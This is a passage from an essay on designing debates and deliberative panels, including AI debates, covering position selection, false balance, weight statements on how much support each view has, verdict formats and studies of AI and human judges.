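Ireland's assembly on abortion, which reported in 2017, shows the usual division of labour. Parliament set the topic. The government appointed a judge, Mary Laffoy, to chair the assembly, whose members were 99 citizens chosen to reflect the population. Laffoy and the assembly's staff chose the speakers with help from a group of academic advisers. The assembly also invited written submissions from the public, received about 13,000, and gave a day to campaign groups from both sides.

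The members voted in stages. They first decided whether to keep the constitutional ban on abortion unchanged, and 87% voted against doing so. Next they chose between deleting the ban and replacing or amending it, and then they considered when abortion should be legal. Before voting, the members discussed a draft of the ballot paper and asked for changes, which gave them an unusually direct check on agenda control.

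Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, rely more on advance checking. The organisers recruit an advisory committee that includes people with opposing views. The committee reviews the briefing booklet for balance and often helps choose the experts. The participants then meet in small groups and agree on questions for the expert panels.

Both methods tend to favour positions that already have organisations behind them. Organisers will look for advisory committee members among charities, churches, professional bodies and parties. In Australia, according to Higley and McAllister, no group had organised nationally for direct election before the 1998 convention, although most people wanted it. A committee made up of the established republican and monarchist groups could have approved a booklet that was balanced between their two positions but left out direct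 election. Organisers should therefore compare the committee's list with surveys and public submissions before treating it as complete.

### Publishing reasons and allowing nominations

The easiest safeguard is for the organiser to publish the positions they considered and why they left each one out. Some reasons are easy to defend, such as that a position nearly duplicates another or answers a different question. "There was only time for two speakers" explains why something had to be left out, but not why a particular position was. An organiser who has to write down a reason like this may notice that it doesn't justify the choice.

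Publishing reasons is not enough to make people accept them. Supporters of an appointed president explained their reasons at length on national television. They argued that direct election would make a ceremonial office political, require far more constitutional change and lead to defeat at a referendum. These were serious arguments, and the deliberative poll suggests that many people found them convincing once they had time to consider them, but most voters never had that time. Many of those who still wanted direct election voted No, and the republic lost even with an appointed president.

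A right to nominate an omitted position is stronger, because it lets outsiders change the list. In 2015 a New Zealand government panel chose four designs for a possible new flag, three of them with a fern. Admirers of another design, Red Peak, collected about 50,000 signatures, and parliament changed the law to add it to the ballot. After that, nobody could say that the panel had kept the public's favourite off the ballot. Red Peak came third, and New Zealanders later voted to keep their old flag.

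Requiring thousands of signatures to nominate a position would exclude the people who most struggle to be heard, such as patients in the last weeks of life. A debate organiser could instead ask for a short statement of the position, one case in which it gives a different answer from every position on the list, and evidence that some informed people hold it. Someone other than the organiser should decide disputed nominations. Without the test for distinct positions, C's opponents could nominate a second version of C and split its vote.

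If there is room for only two speakers, the organiser could draw them by lot from the published list, which would prevent deliberate steering. In the 100-person example, two of the three possible pairs include B, so B would win two-thirds of the time. The other third of the time, the panel would still choose C without hearing about B.

### Running the debate again with different positions

The best check on steering is to run the debate again with a different set of positions and see whether the verdict changes. In the 100-person example, C wins a debate against A but would lose one against B. An organiser who learned this could still report that the panel preferred C to A, but not that it wanted C.

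Running the second debate with the same judges would be a mistake. In Wiegmann and Meyer's third experiment, people's answers to one version of the case depended heavily on whether they had already seen the other. Expertise would not solve this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist*, found that the order of two scenarios influenced philosophers as much as it did other people. A better design would be:

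1. The organiser publishes the full list of positions and decides in advance which sets to test.
2. The organiser assigns each judge at random to one set, and no judge sees a second.
3. Within each set, the order of the speakers varies from judge to judge.
4. After the debate, every judge ranks all the positions on the full list, including any that had no speaker.

The rankings make the test informative. Suppose one group of judges hears A and C, and another hears A, B and C. If B wins in the second group but both groups split the same way between A and C, the first debate only left out a better-liked option. If the second group also splits differently between A and C, adding B changed how the judges compare those two. B's speaker may have said something useful about both, or a longer list may influence people whatever it contains. A third group that hears only A and C, with a note that B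 exists, could help separate these explanations.

Small panels will produce false alarms. With 100 judges in each group and opinion close to even, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance. With 400 in each, the limit is about 7 points. If the 100 people who voted 53 to 47 for C were a sample of a larger public, their vote would be weak evidence that the public prefers C.

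Large reruns would cost less with AI judges, which are useful for finding position sets worth examining more closely. But they are a poor substitute for people, since Carro and colleagues found that a debate format that helped human judges made one AI model much worse at judging. A thousand runs of the same model also show only how that model reacts, which might differ from how people would react.

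An organiser can abuse reruns too. One who wants C to win could keep trying new sets of positions until it does, then report only the last debate. Or the organiser could "test" the verdict by replacing A with an even stricter version of A, which C would also beat. Committing to the sets in advance prevents the first trick. The losing side should choose at least one set to prevent the second, because B's supporters would know which debate to ask for.

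Jeremy Gans, a law professor at Melbourne, has suggested writing a second vote into the Australian constitution. According to a post that Inside Story quotes, Australians would first vote on having a president appointed by parliament, and the same amendment would guarantee a later referendum on direct election, perhaps midway through the second presidency. Supporters of direct election would then have less reason to side with the monarchists in the first vote. The organiser of an AI debate could hold the second vote the same afternoon instead of several years later.

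## Telling the judge how much support each position has

In a debate with one speaker for each position, the judge cannot tell how many people hold each one. An organiser can add a weight statement, which gives the amount of support for each position and the group it comes from. For the 100 deliberators in the assisted dying example, it could read that 35 prefer to allow assisted dying for no one (A), 25 for terminally ill adults (B) and 40 for any competent adult with unbearable suffering (C). Psychologists have tested similar statements, mostly on science, economics and films.

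### Due weight at the BBC

In 2011 the BBC Trust published a review of the BBC's science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He thought the coverage was generally good, but criticised an "over-rigid" approach to impartiality that gave "undue attention to marginal opinion". He imagined a programme in which a mathematician says that two plus two is four, an activist insists it is five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is something like 4.5 but the debate goes on. Jones wanted producers to give each view the prominence its scientific standing deserves, a principle known as due weight.

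When the Trust returned to the subject in 2014, it stressed the importance of establishing "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and making that clear to audiences (quoted in Koehler, 2016, *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*). The BBC also began running workshops on false balance for its reporters. In *The Distorting Reality of ‘False Balance’ in the Media*, Katrina vanden Heuvel praised the BBC as a major media organisation taking meaningful steps against a common fault.

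A debate can give a minority position due weight by adjusting its speaking time or by telling the audience how much support it has. Adjusting the time is hard. If time matched support, a position with 3% support would get 18 words of a 600-word debate. In May 2014 the comedian John Oliver adjusted the number of speakers instead, and had 97 people argue on American television for the scientific view of climate change against three who denied it. Nobody could hear the arguments, as he intended. Telling the audience about the support is easier, and it leaves both speakers enough time to make a case.

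### Two opposing comments beside a complete count

Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested whether people can still get the wrong impression when they know exactly how experts are split. Everyone in his experiments saw a table showing how many experts on a panel took each side. The control group saw only the table. The balance group also read one comment from each side, and Koehler told them how he had picked the comments.

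Three of the experiments used ten films from 2013, with the titles and actors' names removed. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and disagreed about the other five. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received, and estimated its overall score out of 100 on Metacritic, a website that combines reviews. The balance group also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review. The table below shows how many points higher, on average, each group's estimates were for the praised films than for the other five.

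| Experiment | Count only | Count and two opposing reviews | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 35.4 | 34.3 | 0.29 |
| 1b | 33.2 | 32.8 | 0.35 |
| 1c | 35.1 | 30.5 | 0.59 |

The opposing reviews made people distinguish less sharply between the two kinds of film. The effect sizes come from a measure that adjusts for how each person used the scale. They look larger than the differences in points, which were tiny in the first two experiments. In the third, participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the score, so they had to read the excerpts, just as a judge in an AI debate has to read the arguments.

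Koehler also asked participants in the third experiment how much the critics had agreed overall. The balance group gave an average rating of 2.53 and the control group 3.63, a much larger effect than the one on the scores. But people in the balance group had just read twenty excerpts in clashing pairs, and one of the statements they rated was that reviews of a film often disagreed. Some of them may have been describing the excerpts.

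The fourth experiment is closer to a debate about policy. It used a panel of economists at leading American universities, whom the University of Chicago regularly asks whether they agree with a statement. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
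| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Participants rated how much the economists agreed, estimated the chance that two of them picked at random would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 more economists would accept the statement. On the combined measure, reading the two comments made the economists seem less united on the first two statements but made little difference on the others. People who read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on those two statements to guide government policy. Whether the table came before or after the comments had no clear effect on perceived agreement.

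These effects are modest, and the result for the prediction about 20 more economists was not statistically significant. But the comments were only a sentence or two long, and one of the dissenting economists barely disagreed. He or she rejected the statement about taxis because efficiency and welfare are different things, then added that the policy was probably a good one. An AI debater with 300 words and an incentive to win would make a much stronger case for dissent.

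Koehler suggests three explanations. People may give too much weight to a comment even when they know it is unusual. Two speakers may lead them to think of expert opinion as two halves, which pulls their estimates towards the middle, as in Jones's joke about 4.5. Or the disagreement may make them feel unsure. He told The Narwhal, a Canadian news site, that choosing one person to represent each side "crystallizes" the two views. All three explanations could apply to an AI debate. Koehler suspects that a video of two experts debating would distort people's impressions more than the written comments he used.

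### A consensus statement after the arguments

Imundo and Rapp (2021) got more encouraging results in three experiments on climate change. Participants read statements from people who dismissed the problem, either alone or alongside a climate scientist's view. In both cases, participants lowered their estimates of how far experts agreed, and the dissenter's relevant expertise, or lack of it, made no difference. But the estimates did not fall among participants who then read a statement about the broader scientific consensus, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientists' view.

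Imundo and Rapp compared people who read a consensus statement with people who did not, whereas both of Koehler's groups saw the count. Koehler's experiments therefore show that the comments had some effect despite the count, but not how much the count helped. A weight statement could correct most, though not all, of a false impression.

The form of the statement probably also matters. Koehler reports that in earlier research, describing an expert as one of the few who disagree did not fully remove the effect of false balance. Other researchers found that numbers about scientific agreement on vaccines worked better beside a photograph of a scientist or a group of scientists. An organiser could similarly show the judge 100 small figures, with 35 in one colour, 25 in another and 40 in a third.

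Climate change may also be an unusually easy case. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp said people use the consensus view if someone can "remind" them of it. Many of his participants would have heard about that consensus for years. Few judges will know how philosophers or nurses divide over assisted dying, so a weight statement would give them new information, and they may wonder whether to trust it.

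Rapp also said that when two sides appear equal, people may doubt that there is a consensus, become confused about what is true, or choose the more comforting answer. In a debate on eating meat, the more comforting answer for most judges is that they can keep eating it.

Misjudging how much agreement there is can also affect what people want done. PsyPost's *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* describes research in which brief exposure to climate misinformation distorted people's estimates of scientific agreement. The distorted estimates tended to go with less worry and less support for action.

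### Equal time for true and false claims

Giving a false claim equal time can still help people find the truth. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, including that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical ones. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

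Each judge first marked a claim as true or false. In a debate, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In consultancy, the baseline, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. After either format, the judge answered again. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind, which took about 11 minutes on average.

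| Judges | Correct before debate | After debate | Correct before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was clear for the mainstream judges, but for the sceptics it could have been due to chance. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started with the right one kept it in only 39.5% of sessions.

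The comparison with consultancy may overstate debate's advantage. Rahman and colleagues picked the 51 debate judges from the 68 who had already done the consultancy sessions, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore also had practice. The final version of the paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also covers climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4% to 10% across the two subjects.

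These results are compatible with Koehler's, mainly because Koehler asked how far experts agreed, while Rahman and colleagues asked whether a claim was true. A judge could correctly decide that a claim about masks is true and still overestimate how many scientists dispute it, but neither study measured both judgments.

The baselines also differed. Koehler compared two comments and a count with the count alone. That count is hard to improve on if the question is how experts are divided. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with an adviser who was wrong half the time, but did not test a plain statement of what experts had concluded about each claim. Such a statement, if accurate, might have worked better than either format, because the answer key came from checking the claims against scientific papers.

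Judges could also ask a debater to explain a weak point, which probably helped them, whereas Koehler's readers could not reply to a two-sentence comment. The web pages that debaters cited probably helped too. Judges could not open them, but the researchers found accurate sources much easier to collect than misleading ones, so the side defending the truth may have had better material. In a debate on assisted dying, sources can help show what has happened in Oregon, but not how much risk to vulnerable patients a law should accept.

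Arguments do not always help a judge, even when there is a right answer. In experiments on programming and reasoning problems, Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful gain from using debate instead of consultancy. When they removed the speeches and showed AI judges only the proposed answers, accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every condition.

### What people infer from a moral split

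Someone who hears that experts disagree about a carbon tax will probably still think there is a right answer. People may respond differently to moral disagreement. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley, in *Why Are Some Moral Beliefs Perceived to Be More Objective Than Others?* (2012), found that people considered a moral belief more objective when they thought more people shared it. Considering a belief objective means, roughly, thinking that when two people disagree about it, at least one of them must be mistaken.

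Alisabeth Ayars and Shaun Nichols argue in *Rational Learners and Metaethics* (2020) that this can be a reasonable inference and not just a bias towards popular opinions. In their experiments, people took wide agreement as evidence that a moral claim was true for everyone, and divided opinion as evidence that it was true only relative to a person or culture.

An invented example shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose ten people independently answer a moral question with two possible answers. On the universal view, one answer is correct for everybody, and each person has a 90% chance of finding it. On the relative view, the correct answer depends on the person, and each person is equally likely to give either answer. A nine-to-one split is then about 20 times as likely on the universal view as on the relative view, while a five-to-five split is about 165 times as likely on the relative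 view.

The second result depends heavily on how easy the question is. If people have only a 60% chance of finding a universal answer, the even split is 1.2 times as likely on the relative view as on the universal view, so it is almost no evidence. People often split over hard questions that have a correct answer, and many moral questions are hard. Agreement is also weaker evidence if people copied their answers from one another.

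If a debate makes a near-consensus question look evenly split, it could push judges towards relativism about that question. A judge who heard one speaker condemn slavery and another defend it might think opinion is more divided than it is, and conclude that the answer depends on one's point of view. Each step has some support. Koehler found that opposing speakers can lower perceived agreement, as did Imundo and Rapp, and Ayars and Nichols found that lower agreement makes a moral claim seem more relative. But these were separate experiments on different subjects, and nobody seems to have tested whether a staged moral debate has this effect.

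This would not be hard to test. Researchers could choose a moral question on which surveys show near-consensus and randomly assign judges to read the arguments for the usual answer, a two-sided debate, or the same debate with a statement of how much support each position has. They could then ask the judges how many people they think hold each view, and whether two people who disagree could both be right. The effect might be small if the judges know that the organiser assigned the positions.

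The worry is that a judge will adopt relativism because the debate was set up with two speakers. Relativism may be the correct view of some moral questions, and a judge could also reach it through good arguments.

### Writing a weight statement

"Experts are divided" is a poor weight statement because it doesn't say which experts or how they divide. For a debate on whether it is wrong to eat meat, an organiser could write:

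> In a 2020 survey of English-speaking philosophers, 48% thought it permissible in ordinary circumstances to eat both meat and other animal products, 27% chose vegetarianism and 18% veganism. The other 7% gave another answer or none. In a 2023 Gallup poll of Americans, 4% called themselves vegetarian and 1% vegan. Gallup asked what people eat, and some meat-eaters may think eating meat is wrong. The speakers have equal time so that each can make a full case, not because their views have equal support.

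Naming both groups is the most important part. A judge who saw only the philosophers' answers would think opinion was closely divided, and one who saw only the Gallup poll would think almost nobody objected to meat. The statement also separates what people do from what they think is right, and includes the philosophers who chose none of the main options. The last two sentences explain the equal time, in case the judge takes it as a sign of equal support.

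First choices alone can mislead the judge. In the assisted dying example, they would make B look like the weakest position, even though it wins the head-to-head comparisons. If the organiser has full rankings, the statement should include the head-to-head results.

The organiser should also check where the numbers come from. If 500 people sign a letter that one campaigner wrote, their signatures show that 500 people support it, but not that 500 people reached the answer independently. Readers often miss this difference, and tend to be as confident in a claim that several reports took from one source as in a claim with several independent sources. When no good survey exists, the statement should make that clear and not give a guessed percentage, which would be worse than no figure.

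### Comparing speaking time with support

One way to measure how far a debate's speaking time departs from the support for each position is to find the absolute difference between each position's share of the time and its share of support, add up these differences, and halve the total. The result is 0 if the shares match and 1 if all the time goes to positions that nobody supports.

| Debate | Differences | Score |
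|---|---|---|
| Two speakers with equal time, support 97% and 3% | 0.47 + 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A and C only, support 35%, 25% and 40% | 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.10 | 0.25 |
| A, B and C with equal time, same support | 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.07 | 0.08 |

The score is the fraction of speaking time that would have to be reallocated for each position's share of time to match its share of support. In the debate between A and C, for example, a quarter of the time would have to go to B. Political scientists use the same formula, called the Loosemore–Hanby index, to compare parties' shares of votes and seats. It is only an illustration here, not an established measure of false balance.

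Two debates can get similar scores for different reasons, so the judge needs the separate differences to see which fault a debate has. The 0.47 comes entirely from giving a tiny minority half the time, which risks false balance, while the 0.25 comes entirely from leaving out B.

The score also depends on whose support the organiser counts. Suppose two speakers get equal time, one arguing that eating meat is wrong and the other that it is acceptable. The score is 0.07 using the philosophers' answers and 0.45 using the Gallup figures, with vegetarians and vegans as a proxy for people who think that eating meat is wrong.

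Organisers should treat a high score as a sign that the debate needs a prominent weight statement, rather than try to get the score as close to 0 as possible. A score near 0 would leave unpopular positions with too little time to make an argument, and the score does not account for the quality of the arguments. Equal time does not guarantee equal influence either. Carro and colleagues found that an AI judge favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns.

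### Popularity and pressure on the judge

One objection to weight statements, which tell the judge how much support each position has, is that a popular moral view can be wrong. In 1785, for example, most English people were wrong to condemn sex between men. Moral philosophers have examined more arguments than most people have, but they have no agreed measurements like those behind the consensus on climate change.

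The mathematics of voting does not remove this difficulty. If 1,001 people answer a two-option question independently, the majority is almost certain to be right when each person has a 55% chance of being right, and almost certain to be wrong when each has a 45% chance. Past results can help show which case applies to a factual question, but using them for a moral question would require people to agree first on which past answers were right.

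This objection applies to using a weight statement as an argument for a position, but not to giving the judge one. A judge who hears two speakers will form some impression of how opinion is divided, and an accurate figure is better than a guess based on the number of speakers. The statement can include a note that it describes what people think and that the judge should base the decision on the arguments.

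Such a reminder may not be enough, because other people's opinions influence moral judgements directly. In *Morality and Conformity* (2013), Payel Kundu and Denise Dellarosa Cummins asked participants to judge moral dilemmas either alone or in a group of actors posing as other participants. When the actors gave unusual answers, the real participants became more willing to accept acts that most people condemn and less willing to accept acts that most people allow. A printed percentage probably exerts less pressure than a room full of people, but it could sway a judge in the same way.

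Goodwin and Darley found that people who considered a moral belief objective were less open to someone who disagreed, and thought worse of that person's morals. A weight statement reporting near-consensus could protect a judge from false balance, but these results suggest it could also make it harder for a dissenter with a good argument to get a fair hearing.

An organiser can also steer the judge by choosing which true figure to report. A campaigner for vegetarianism would quote the figures for philosophers, and a meat producer would quote Gallup's. The people who check the list of positions should therefore check the weight statement too, and each side should be able to ask for another group's figures.

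On an open question such as assisted dying, it would be sensible for the judge to vote twice, giving a provisional verdict after reading the debate and a final one after reading the weight statement. If the organiser publishes both verdicts, anyone can see how much the figures changed the result. A judge who switches from A to C after learning that C is more popular was probably influenced by the figures, although some judges may have good reasons to reconsider when many informed people disagree with them.

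The order should be different for a near-consensus question, especially with a public audience. Readers can easily miss or drop a caveat at the end, as happened with the Klan note, so the weight statement has to appear at the start. The organiser can repeat it just before the verdict, since Imundo and Rapp's participants read their consensus statement after the arguments. With this order, the organiser can't see what the judge would have decided without the figures. That is a small loss on a question like slavery, but a panel looking for errors in the prevailing view should still vote before seeing the figures.

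## Which verdicts the judge may return

In a debate on assisted dying, one side may argue for A (allow it for no one) and the other for C (allow it for any competent adult with unbearable suffering). A judge who prefers B (allow it for terminally ill adults) cannot say so if the only verdicts are A and C. The organiser can allow other verdicts, but each one changes what the debaters have an incentive to say.

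### Six kinds of verdict

| Verdict | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One winner | Which of the debated positions the judge prefers | How close the decision was, and any position without a speaker |
| Tie | That the judge cannot separate the two | Whether both cases were strong or both weak |
| A score for each position | How strong each case seemed | Sometimes the order, when scores bunch together |
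| Probabilities over all listed positions | The judge's uncertainty, including about positions without a speaker | What to do about it |
| "Neither" | That both debated positions fail | Which is less bad, and what would be better |
| "The question is badly put" | A fault in the question | Any answer to it |

Naming one winner keeps the debate zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Allowing a tie also keeps it zero-sum if each side gets half a point, but it gives the weaker debater a reason to argue that the question is too close to call. A debater with a one-in-five chance of winning can expect a fifth of a point on average, which is less than the half point from a tie. Arguing for a tie might be honest in a debate about assisted dying, but in a debate about slavery, the half point would reward a debater for creating false balance.

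A verdict of "neither" causes trouble if it gives both debaters nothing, because they then share an interest in hiding the faults their positions have in common. A and C, for example, both rule out helping a dying patient who is comfortable and wants to choose when to die. Both debaters would avoid mentioning that patient, since the judge might then reject both positions. Giving each side half a point for "neither" removes the shared interest. A losing debater would then try to get both positions rejected, which at least exposes their faults.

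Scores have a similar problem if each debater's reward is its own score, because both can earn nine out of ten and neither gains by correcting the other. The organiser should instead reward each debater for the gap between its score and its opponent's.

Of these verdicts, only probabilities can show that the judge favours B after a debate between A and C, for example by giving B 45%, A 30% and C 25%. But if each debater's reward is the probability the judge gives its own position, both gain by discrediting B, which no debater defends. If each is instead rewarded for the difference between its own probability and its opponent's, they cannot both gain by attacking B. The organiser should also add "something else" to the list, because the probabilities must add up to 100% even if the list is incomplete.

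A judge who finds the question badly put has usually noticed a false assumption or an ambiguous word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that an AI model applying a standard with several meanings has to pick one of them. In position C, "unbearable" could mean that the patient finds the suffering unbearable or that a doctor agrees. Two judges who read the word differently could vote for opposite sides without disagreeing about any patient. A losing debater can seek this verdict by quibbling over definitions, so a judge who returns it should have to write a better question and explain how the answer might change.

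### How AI judges treated questions that divide people

A judge might not use every verdict it is allowed to return. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested how often AI models stayed neutral on questions with no consensus. They assembled about 900 questions from ten datasets, covering moral dilemmas, causes, matters of taste, ambiguous stories, unsolved scientific problems, public controversies and social norms. Where a dataset recorded how people had answered, they generally kept questions on which no more than 70% gave the same answer. For most of the other datasets, they selected questions by subject matter. One question was whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and the researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about which questions belong in such a collection.

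Radharapu and colleagues limited each question to two possible stances because they thought neutrality would be hard to measure across a wide range of open-ended answers. Their results therefore show whether a judge will declare a tie between two positions, but not whether it would detect that a third is missing.

They tested five models in these roles:

1. As an answer generator, the model answered the question itself and could say that it was debatable.
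2. As a pairwise judge, it compared two short texts, one for each stance, and could declare a tie.
3. As a pointwise judge, it gave each text a score from 0 to 10. Equal scores counted as neutral.
4. In a debate, two copies argued for opposite stances over three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

The appendix gives separate figures for two sets of moral dilemmas. MoCa has 43 stories, including one in which doctors could save four patients from paralysis by a procedure that would paralyse a fifth. Scruples has 100 posts from people asking Reddit whether they behaved badly, which split readers evenly. The table shows the percentage of neutral verdicts.

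| Model | Dilemmas | Answer generator | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | MoCa | 40 | 3 | 60 | 1 |
| | Scruples | 79 | 26 | 86 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | MoCa | 84 | 39 | 34 | 30 |
| | Scruples | 73 | 11 | 38 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MoCa | 47 | 1 | 29 | 5 |
| | Scruples | 22 | 1 | 32 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MoCa | 74 | 3 | 32 | 53 |
| | Scruples | 45 | 1 | 32 | 60 |
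| Mistral 7B | MoCa | 79 | 14 | 21 | 19 |
| | Scruples | 99 | 27 | 40 | 26 |

Every model was less neutral as a pairwise judge than when it answered directly. Neutrality was also lower in debate in every comparison but one of the ten, Llama 3.1 8B on the Reddit posts. Across the whole benchmark, changing the debaters had little effect on how often a given judge declared a tie. Radharapu and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's stance is inherent and does not depend on how persuasive the debaters are.

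Models gave neutral answers much more often when the prompt offered neutrality as an option. GPT-4o's answers to the MoCa stories were neutral 30% of the time when it answered freely and 84% of the time when neutrality was an explicit option. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 21% and 73%. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that models stick to the options they are given, and a question like "Should the patient undergo the procedure?" suggests yes or no. The difference may be exaggerated because some of the prompts also told the model to feel free to see merit in both sides.

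Neutrality fell among judges even though they could always declare a tie, probably because a tie meant that the two texts were equally good, not that the moral question was open. The pairwise judges compared how helpful, relevant, accurate and deep the texts were, so a judge could think the procedure is debatable and still find one text better argued. When GPT-4o compared one-word answers instead, it declared ties on 96% of the MoCa stories, mostly because both answers were so poor. An organiser who wants to know whether the moral question is open should ask that separately from which debater argued better.

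### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of roles on current models, and the narrower studies disagree. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which of two patients should receive a kidney. Human participants often chose to flip a coin when they could, but the models rarely did. The models were still decisive when the researchers replaced the coin-flip option with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither" or "I need more information".

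Training some smaller models on people's decisions made them give indecisive answers more often, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the human participant had made a choice.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite in 24 models. When comparing pairs of abstract values, the models answered "equal preference" or "depends" 48% to 100% of the time. In concrete dilemmas, some still chose a side, but versions of one small Mistral model were neutral in nearly every case. The neutral options available probably explain much of the difference from the kidney study. It is hard to deny that the choice between truthfulness and privacy depends on the situation, whereas flipping a coin for a kidney is itself a decision about who lives.

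More recent models can be very decisive. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which used 20 moral dilemmas, only about 0.5% of replies from the Opus family and 1.1% from the GPT family counted as noncommittal. Offering more verdicts doesn't guarantee varied answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen allowed five verdicts on Reddit posts, but GPT-4.1's first-round answers cleared the writer and blamed someone else 79% to 85% of the time.

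People and models do choose extra options when these are substantive. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two alternatives to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side, and the other reframed the problem, for instance by including a person the original options ignored. Human participants chose one of the alternatives about 60% of the time, whether people or GPT-5 had written them. Fifteen models did so 41% of the time on average when people had written the alternatives, and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not be the cause of this difference. Still, an organiser who uses an AI judge should be careful about letting an AI model write the third option.

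### Splitting the difference

Some judges avoid choosing a side by going halfway, which is a particular danger when the answer is a number. In a debate about how much of their income well-off people ought to give to people in extreme poverty, a judge who splits the difference will settle on 25% if the debaters say 0% and 50%, but on 5% if they say 0% and 10%. The two verdicts differ by a factor of five because the organiser chose a different opponent for the debater who says 0%, even though nothing about poverty or the duties of the rich has changed.

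A moderate verdict can look wiser than either extreme, so readers may not notice where it came from. It is a mistake to treat the range of positions in the debate as evidence about the right answer, because the range may only reflect whom the organiser invited. A verdict of 25% isn't necessarily wrong, since a judge might have a reason for it, for example that giving more would prevent people from looking after their own children. But that reason would still apply in a debate between 0% and 10%. Giving a second group of judges the narrower debate would help show whether judges base their verdict on the arguments or on the range.

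Splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration. A debater who thinks people should give 20% can get that result against an opponent at 0% by demanding 40%. Major League Baseball discourages this in salary arbitration by requiring the panel to pick either the player's figure or the club's, which gives each side a reason to name a figure the panel will find reasonable. The same rule would suit a debate in which the debaters choose their own figures, but not one in which the organiser has already assigned 0% and 50%.

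Averaging a panel's votes can produce a midpoint that nobody supports. If half the judges say 0% and half say 50%, the mean is 25%. A panel in which everyone says 25% has the same mean, so the organiser should publish the distribution of answers.

### The compromise effect

People are also drawn to the middle when they choose from a list. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989), 372 students chose between products such as calculators, where models with more functions broke down more often. A calculator with 16 functions got 48% of choices when it was the middle option of three, and 26% when it was at one end. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. Psychologists call this the compromise effect.

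*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others, although the size of the effect depended heavily on the method.

Simonson argues that people who are unsure how to weigh two qualities find the middle option easier to justify and safer if others will judge their choice. Moral judges are often in this position, so the preference for the middle option could well carry over to them. It is less clear whether asking them for reasons makes it worse. In Simonson's pilot study, students who expected to defend their choices showed a stronger effect, but in the main study the difference was small and not statistically significant.

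Law provides some evidence closer to moral judgement. In *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996) found that people evaluated the same option more favourably when it was intermediate than when it was extreme. Removing the middle verdicts may also affect the outcome. In 1969 Ronald August, a white Detroit policeman, stood trial for murdering a black teenager at the Algiers Motel. The judge refused to let the jury consider second-degree murder or manslaughter, over the objections of both prosecution and defence, and the jury acquitted August. According to *Latitude and severity of sentencing options*, many lawyers believed that the missing verdicts led directly to the acquittal. That is only an opinion about one case, and the jury was all white, which may also help explain the acquittal.

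AI judges may also be susceptible to the compromise effect. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports strong signs of it in GPT-4 when the model chose between job candidates, and weaker signs in GPT-3.5.

However, people sometimes prefer a middle option in a moral dilemma for reasons other than which options are listed. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war. Bombing civilians would shorten the war and save a larger number of soldiers, and in most scenarios participants could choose to sacrifice some civilians but not all. Of the participants, 71% chose an intermediate option at least once.

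Most of those who compromised were also consistent. Across 21 scenarios, their choices never implied that one outcome was both more and less right than another. Consistency alone doesn't rule out splitting the difference, because always going halfway is a consistent rule. Better evidence against it is that people's answers depended on the facts of the case. On average, they chose to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, and a smaller share when the soldiers had volunteered. Someone who simply picked the middle would have ignored both facts. The psychologist Joshua Greene defends a different account of how people reach such judgements, but Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) quote him in *Reply to Greene* as saying that his theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments".

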